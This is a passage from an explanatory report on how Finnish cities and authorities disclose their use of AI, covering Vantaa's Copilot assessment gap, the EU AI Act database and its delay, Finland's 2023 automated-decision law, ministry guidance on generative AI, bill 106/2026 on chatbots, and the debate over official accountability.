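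The city had carried out data protection assessments for the last two. For Copilot it had only a technical review, which did not consider the risks to personal data, and no responsible director had approved the tool for such data. The city's data protection officer concluded that employees should stop processing personal data in Copilot until the city had done the assessment. According to the officer, the gap arose because the divisions are supposed to assess tools that serve all of them together, and in practice nobody does. In January 2026 the city's management decided to hire two people for two years to clear the backlog of assessments.

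This report cannot replace a register, because the main review names the tools without describing how they work, and a chatbot that handled no personal data would not appear. Helsinki's register did not inspire it, since Vantaa wrote its first such report for 2018, when the EU's data protection regulation began to apply. But it includes criticism from an official whose job is to find faults, which Helsinki's and Kela's registers lack. A Vantaa resident can learn from it that the city broke its own rules with a tool that all its divisions use, which departments are unlikely to disclose when they describe their own systems.

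### The EU database

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will introduce a compulsory database of high-risk AI systems. Whittaker, a lawyer, mentioned the plan for it in *Does your city use AI?* when the Act was still a proposal. Providers must enter their high-risk systems in the database. Public authorities, including cities and national bodies such as Kela, must register themselves and their use of a system before they start using it.

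The duty applies to the systems in Annex III of the Act, which lists sensitive uses in areas such as education, recruitment, public benefits and law enforcement. Most of the database will be public, but entries on law enforcement, migration and border control go into a closed section. The public will therefore still not see much of what Cath and Jansen most wanted city registers to reveal. Systems that serve as safety components in critical infrastructure go into national registers.

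The rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The Annex III rules will now apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. In practice, the duty to register should start then too, because it depends on whether a system counts as high-risk.

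Most of Helsinki's listed chatbots would probably not qualify as high-risk. They answer questions about flats, invoices or summer job vouchers, but someone else decides who gets a flat or a voucher. Hester, the health and social services chatbot, comes closest. It would probably qualify if it assessed whether a person was entitled to a service or ranked emergency patients by urgency, but according to its entry, it only gives information and passes people to staff. Even the planned parking cameras might not qualify, because they would read number plates rather than faces.

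The Act's transparency duties do cover the chatbots. They have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm COBALT points out, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. Among other things, they require a chatbot's provider to make sure that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

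## Finnish rules and guidance on AI in public offices

Finland had its own transparency rules for automation before the AI Act's began to apply. Since 1 May 2023, an authority that starts making automated decisions has had to say so in each decision and publish its grounds for automating on its website. These rules are much narrower in scope than Helsinki's register, but they are compulsory.

### Automated decisions

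Finnish authorities were automating decisions long before any general law covered the practice. Vainio and Helin (2023), two ministry officials, gave the Tax Administration and Kela as examples in their presentation of the new legislation, *Julkisen hallinnon automaattisen päätöksenteon lainsäädäntö*. According to the Finnish Parliament's committee report *Betänkande FvUB 39/2022 rd*, the deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice, who both oversee legality, had concluded that automation at both bodies lacked the necessary legal basis. The EU's data protection regulation was also a problem because it prohibits fully automated decisions about individuals unless national law allows them and provides suitable safeguards.

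Parliament responded by amending two laws. *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), published in the Swedish-language statute book, Finlands författningssamling, added the conditions for automating a decision to the Administrative Procedure Act. An authority may let a system close a case without a person reviewing and approving the result if nothing in the case calls for individual judgement, or if an official has already judged the points that do. For example, a system could check whether an applicant's income is below a fixed limit. An official would have to decide whether somebody had a good excuse for missing a deadline, but the system could then finish the case.

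The system must also follow processing rules that a person has written in advance. This condition matters most for AI because it rules out a system that derives its own criteria from past cases, or a language model that someone simply asks to decide. Traficom, the Finnish Transport and Communications Agency, accordingly tells its customers that it does not use learning AI in automated decisions.

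People can ask for a free review of a whole automated decision unless the authority granted what they asked for and nobody else is affected. A human must decide the request for review.

The duties to document and publish are in the Information Management Act, the Finnish law on how public authorities handle data and information systems. Finlands författningssamling's *Lag om ändring av lagen om informationshantering inom den offentliga förvaltningen* (2023) added a chapter on automated decisions to it. An authority must now:

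- document its processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful, including how the system avoids discrimination, establishes the facts and gives reasons
- check before launch, and after every change, that the system matches this documentation
- monitor the decisions, correct any error that could affect an outcome without delay, and record the error and its consequences
- be able to show, for at least five years after each decision, which rules the system applied and where a human took part.

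The authority must name the people responsible for quality before and after launch, and record who approved the rules. The names matter because Finnish public officials are legally responsible for their work, whatever tools they use, a principle called official accountability (*virkavastuu*). When a computer rejects an application, no official has made that decision, so the law holds the people who approved and supervised the system responsible.

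Most of this paperwork stays inside the authority, but the public can see the deployment decision, which the authority must make before it starts using the system. The decision states why the conditions are met, which legal provisions apply, when use should begin, who made the decision and whom to contact. The authority must publish every deployment decision in force on its website and explain where it automates decisions, on what grounds, and what customers need to know about their rights. Each automated decision must also state where to find the deployment decision behind it.

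A deployment decision is in some ways better than an entry in Helsinki's register. It has a date and a legal basis, and Helsinki's schema includes neither. It is also much more likely to be read. Few people browse a city's register, but anyone whose case the computer decided learns about it in the decision itself, and most people will read a letter about their own benefit or permit.

The published decisions still do not form a register. An authority must list the documents behind its deployment decision but need not publish them, and once it retires a system, it only has to keep the decision on file. Each authority publishes on its own website, so anyone who wanted to know how many official decisions are automated in Finland would have to check every site. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) lists its automated procedures, with a description and deployment decision for each.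 The Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), which keeps registers for the justice system, explains in *Automated decision-making* that it makes a separate deployment decision for each kind of matter it automates.

The larger gap comes from the definition of an automated decision. PRH also has a system that drafts decisions for an official to handle, and it points out that this is not automated decision-making under the Act. The distinction is reasonable in law, but an official with a long queue of drafts may not change many of them. An authority could draft decisions with a far more sophisticated system than it uses to make them, and these provisions would not require it to tell anyone. The disclosure requirements therefore cover rule-based software that many people would hesitate to call AI, but not most of the systems they would call AI.

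### Guidance on generative AI

In February 2025, the Finnish Ministry of Finance published guidance on using generative AI to support officials' work. This came five months after its report on early trials, *Experiments using generative AI in public administration* (2024). An English version of the guidance followed in March. The guidance is not legally binding itself, but it is based on binding duties that come from the AI Act, the data protection regulation and official accountability.

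The Finnish Ministry of Finance's budget department sent Parliament's Committee for the Future a memo on 22 October 2025, *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen budjetin valmistelussa ja vaikutusten seurannassa*, describing how the guidance works in practice. The committee was interested in using AI to prepare the budget and estimate the effects of policy, and the department's answer was rather discouraging.

The first obstacle was official accountability. Officials answer for every document they prepare, even if a tool wrote it. Because generative AI can produce false or skewed information, an official has to know the source material well enough to check the result. This takes up part of the time the tool was supposed to save.

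Under the guidance, officials should also be open about their sources, whether they use generative AI or any other tool. The department conceded that this could be difficult because suppliers may not disclose their methods and sources, partly to protect trade secrets. Officials can name the tool and cite the documents they checked, but not training data that the supplier keeps secret.

Estimates of how a reform will affect employment rely on research data that officials need a permit to use. The data may contain personal data and confidential information, sometimes in anonymised form. Under the guidance, officials cannot enter such material into AI services. This seriously restricts the use of AI for these estimates, because much of the analysis requires the data.

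Another reason the department gave was that, as far as it understood, the tools' training material did not include scientific research, partly because of copyright. This is the weakest part of the memo, because it is hard to be confident about what the training material lacks when suppliers do not disclose it, and much research is openly available online.

The ministry found the tools effective for programming and calculation problems, translation and summaries. It had not yet used them widely to write the explanatory text of the budget, but expected use to grow. At the time, the government mainly had general software such as Microsoft Copilot, and the department thought tools trained on tailored material might save more work.

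The rules and guidance do not give the public a list of AI tools. The duty to be open about sources applies to individual texts, so a reader might learn that an official used AI for one report but not which systems the ministry has. Members of the committee learned about Copilot because they asked.

A Ministry of Finance survey from early 2025 gives an idea of how much AI such a list would have contained. It covered 54 organisations and 129 projects, of which the ministry analysed 126. Only 11 were in production. The organisations' own staff were named as users in 112 answers, and customers or citizens in 53, so some projects evidently served both. This balance suggests that much of this AI, like most of Kela's, was not visible to residents. The figures are nearly two years old, and many of the trials will since have ended or become routine.

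Respondents mentioned invented content in 44 of 89 answers to the same survey, which supports the budget department's caution. 87% of organisations had internal policies, but such policies do not always reach the people using the tools, as Vantaa found with Copilot.

Other parts of the central government have added their own guidance. The Prime Minister's Office has written common guidelines for the responsible use of generative AI in the government, and officials share their experiences in a government-wide network, according to the OECD (2025). The network should help ministries find out what other ministries are using, but the public is not part of it. The State Treasury, which provides shared services to other state bodies, has a governance model for AI. A 2026 recommendation covers how to apply the Information Management Act to AI systems. Both are written for authorities. A recommendation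 can help an authority organize its records, but it cannot extend the Act's duty to publish beyond automated decisions.

### Chatbots and the 2026 bill

Since May 2023, the Act on the Provision of Digital Services has set conditions for automated advice from chatbots. One condition is that an authority must make sure in advance that the content is correct. Authorities can easily do this for a rule-based chatbot, but they cannot check a generative chatbot's answers in advance. Legislators chose this wording deliberately because they could not yet settle who would be accountable for an AI system's advice and wanted to see what the EU would decide.

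Under this condition, Helsinki could hardly have replaced its rule-based chatbots with generative ones for advising residents since 2023, so the absence of generative chatbots from the register is no sign of secrecy. The condition does not explain why Copilot is missing, because the Act covers services for the public, not tools for staff.

The government now wants to loosen the condition. It submitted bill 106/2026 to Parliament on 4 June 2026 and explains its reasons in *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till lag om ändring av lagen* (2026). A working group that included Kela and the Tax Administration had concluded that new technology could help maintain the level of advice as staff numbers fell. The Constitutional Law Committee, which examines whether bills comply with the constitution, had also urged the government to legislate quickly on the use of AI in advice.

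| | Law since May 2023 | Bill 106/2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The authority makes sure in advance that the content is correct | The authority takes measures in advance to keep the advice lawful, and assesses how likely errors are and what they would lead to |
| Discrimination | No specific duty in the section on advice | The authority assesses the risk before launch and corrects any discriminatory effects |
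| Notice to the user | The user is talking to an automated service | The same |
| Human contact | The user can reach a person at the authority | The user can get advice from a person |
| Record of the conversation | The user can save it | The same |
| Responsibility | A named person monitors quality | Named people answer for all the duties, and the authority documents what it has done |
| Public list of systems | None | None |

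The change in the first row would allow generative AI. An authority would no longer have to guarantee every answer, but it would have to plan for wrong ones and promptly correct any faults that could endanger people's legal protection. This is probably the only workable rule for generative chatbots. It also moves some of the risk to the person asking, who may not know that an answer is wrong until it has harmed them.

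Accountability was the main difficulty in the drafting. In its opinions on automated decisions, the Constitutional Law Committee has refused to accept official accountability that is only artificial. The government's approach holds officials responsible for introducing and supervising the chatbot, including choosing and checking its source material. Officials are less directly connected to the chatbot's answers than to automated decisions, where they have approved the rules behind every outcome. The government acknowledges this difference and argues that it makes checks before launch and monitoring afterwards especially important.

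A second difficulty is telling where advice ends and a decision begins. A parent who learns from a chatbot that she is not entitled to an allowance may never apply, and she cannot appeal against the answer because it is not a decision. The duty to offer a human adviser helps only if people doubt the answer enough to ask for one. The University of Helsinki Legal Tech Lab's *Lausunto luonnoksesta hallituksen esitykseksi digipalvelulain 6a §:n muuttamisesta* (2026), a statement on the draft, focused on the quality of advice, legal protection, profiling and the interpretation of the AI Act.

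Users would know that they were talking to a machine, as current law requires. The authority would have to document its measures, but it would not have to publish them or a list of its chatbots. A resident could request the documents under Finland's law on the openness of government activities, but would first have to know that the system existed.

The EU database of high-risk AI will not fill this gap. The government points out that the AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include taxation, customs duties, population registration or business licences. A large part of the population could therefore get advice from a tax chatbot that is not in any public list.

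The government intended the new rules to apply from 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible after that. It asked for an opinion from the Constitutional Law Committee. Parliament does not appear to have passed the bill yet. An authority could keep running an existing chatbot under the old rules until it made more than minor changes to the chatbot. If Helsinki rebuilt Hester with generative AI, the new rules would apply, but they would not require the city to update Hester's entry in the register.

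### The argument over accountability

In September 2026, *Helsingin Sanomat*, Finland's largest newspaper, reported that Humppila, a small municipality in the south of the country, had begun using AI for tasks previously done by its administrative director and technical director. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reports that Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo then opened an investigation on her own initiative into which tasks the municipality gives to AI and who is accountable for the results. She does not suspect misconduct. If people in Humppila still make the decisions, the 2023 provisions on automated decisions do not apply, however much of the preparation the AI has done.

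According to Demokraatti's *EK* (2026), the Confederation of Finnish Industries (EK) wants the constitution changed to allow automated decisions, with more of the responsibility falling on senior officials and organisations. EK argues that the constitution's provision on official accountability needlessly slows the use of AI, because individual officials are in principle responsible for all decisions.

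In its reported argument, EK overlooks the 2023 legislation, which already lets authorities automate routine decisions if the system follows rules written by people. EK has a stronger case if it means learning or generative systems, which cannot meet that condition. But the condition is in an ordinary Act, so Parliament could change it without amending the constitution, provided the Constitutional Law Committee was satisfied that a human remained accountable. Sharing responsibility across an organisation might make the committee harder to satisfy, because a person harmed by a wrong decision would find it more difficult to establish who was accountable.

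Prime Minister Petteri Orpo also commissioned the business executive Arto Tenhunen to report on how public administration could use AI effectively. The Prime Minister's Office received the report in October 2026 and had not published it by 11 November, according to Demokraatti's *HS* (2026). *Helsingin Sanomat* obtained a copy and found it critical of the state's earlier digital projects and of Finland's current AI policy. The office denied shelving the report, and Harri Martikainen, head of its strategy department, said it was not yet finished.
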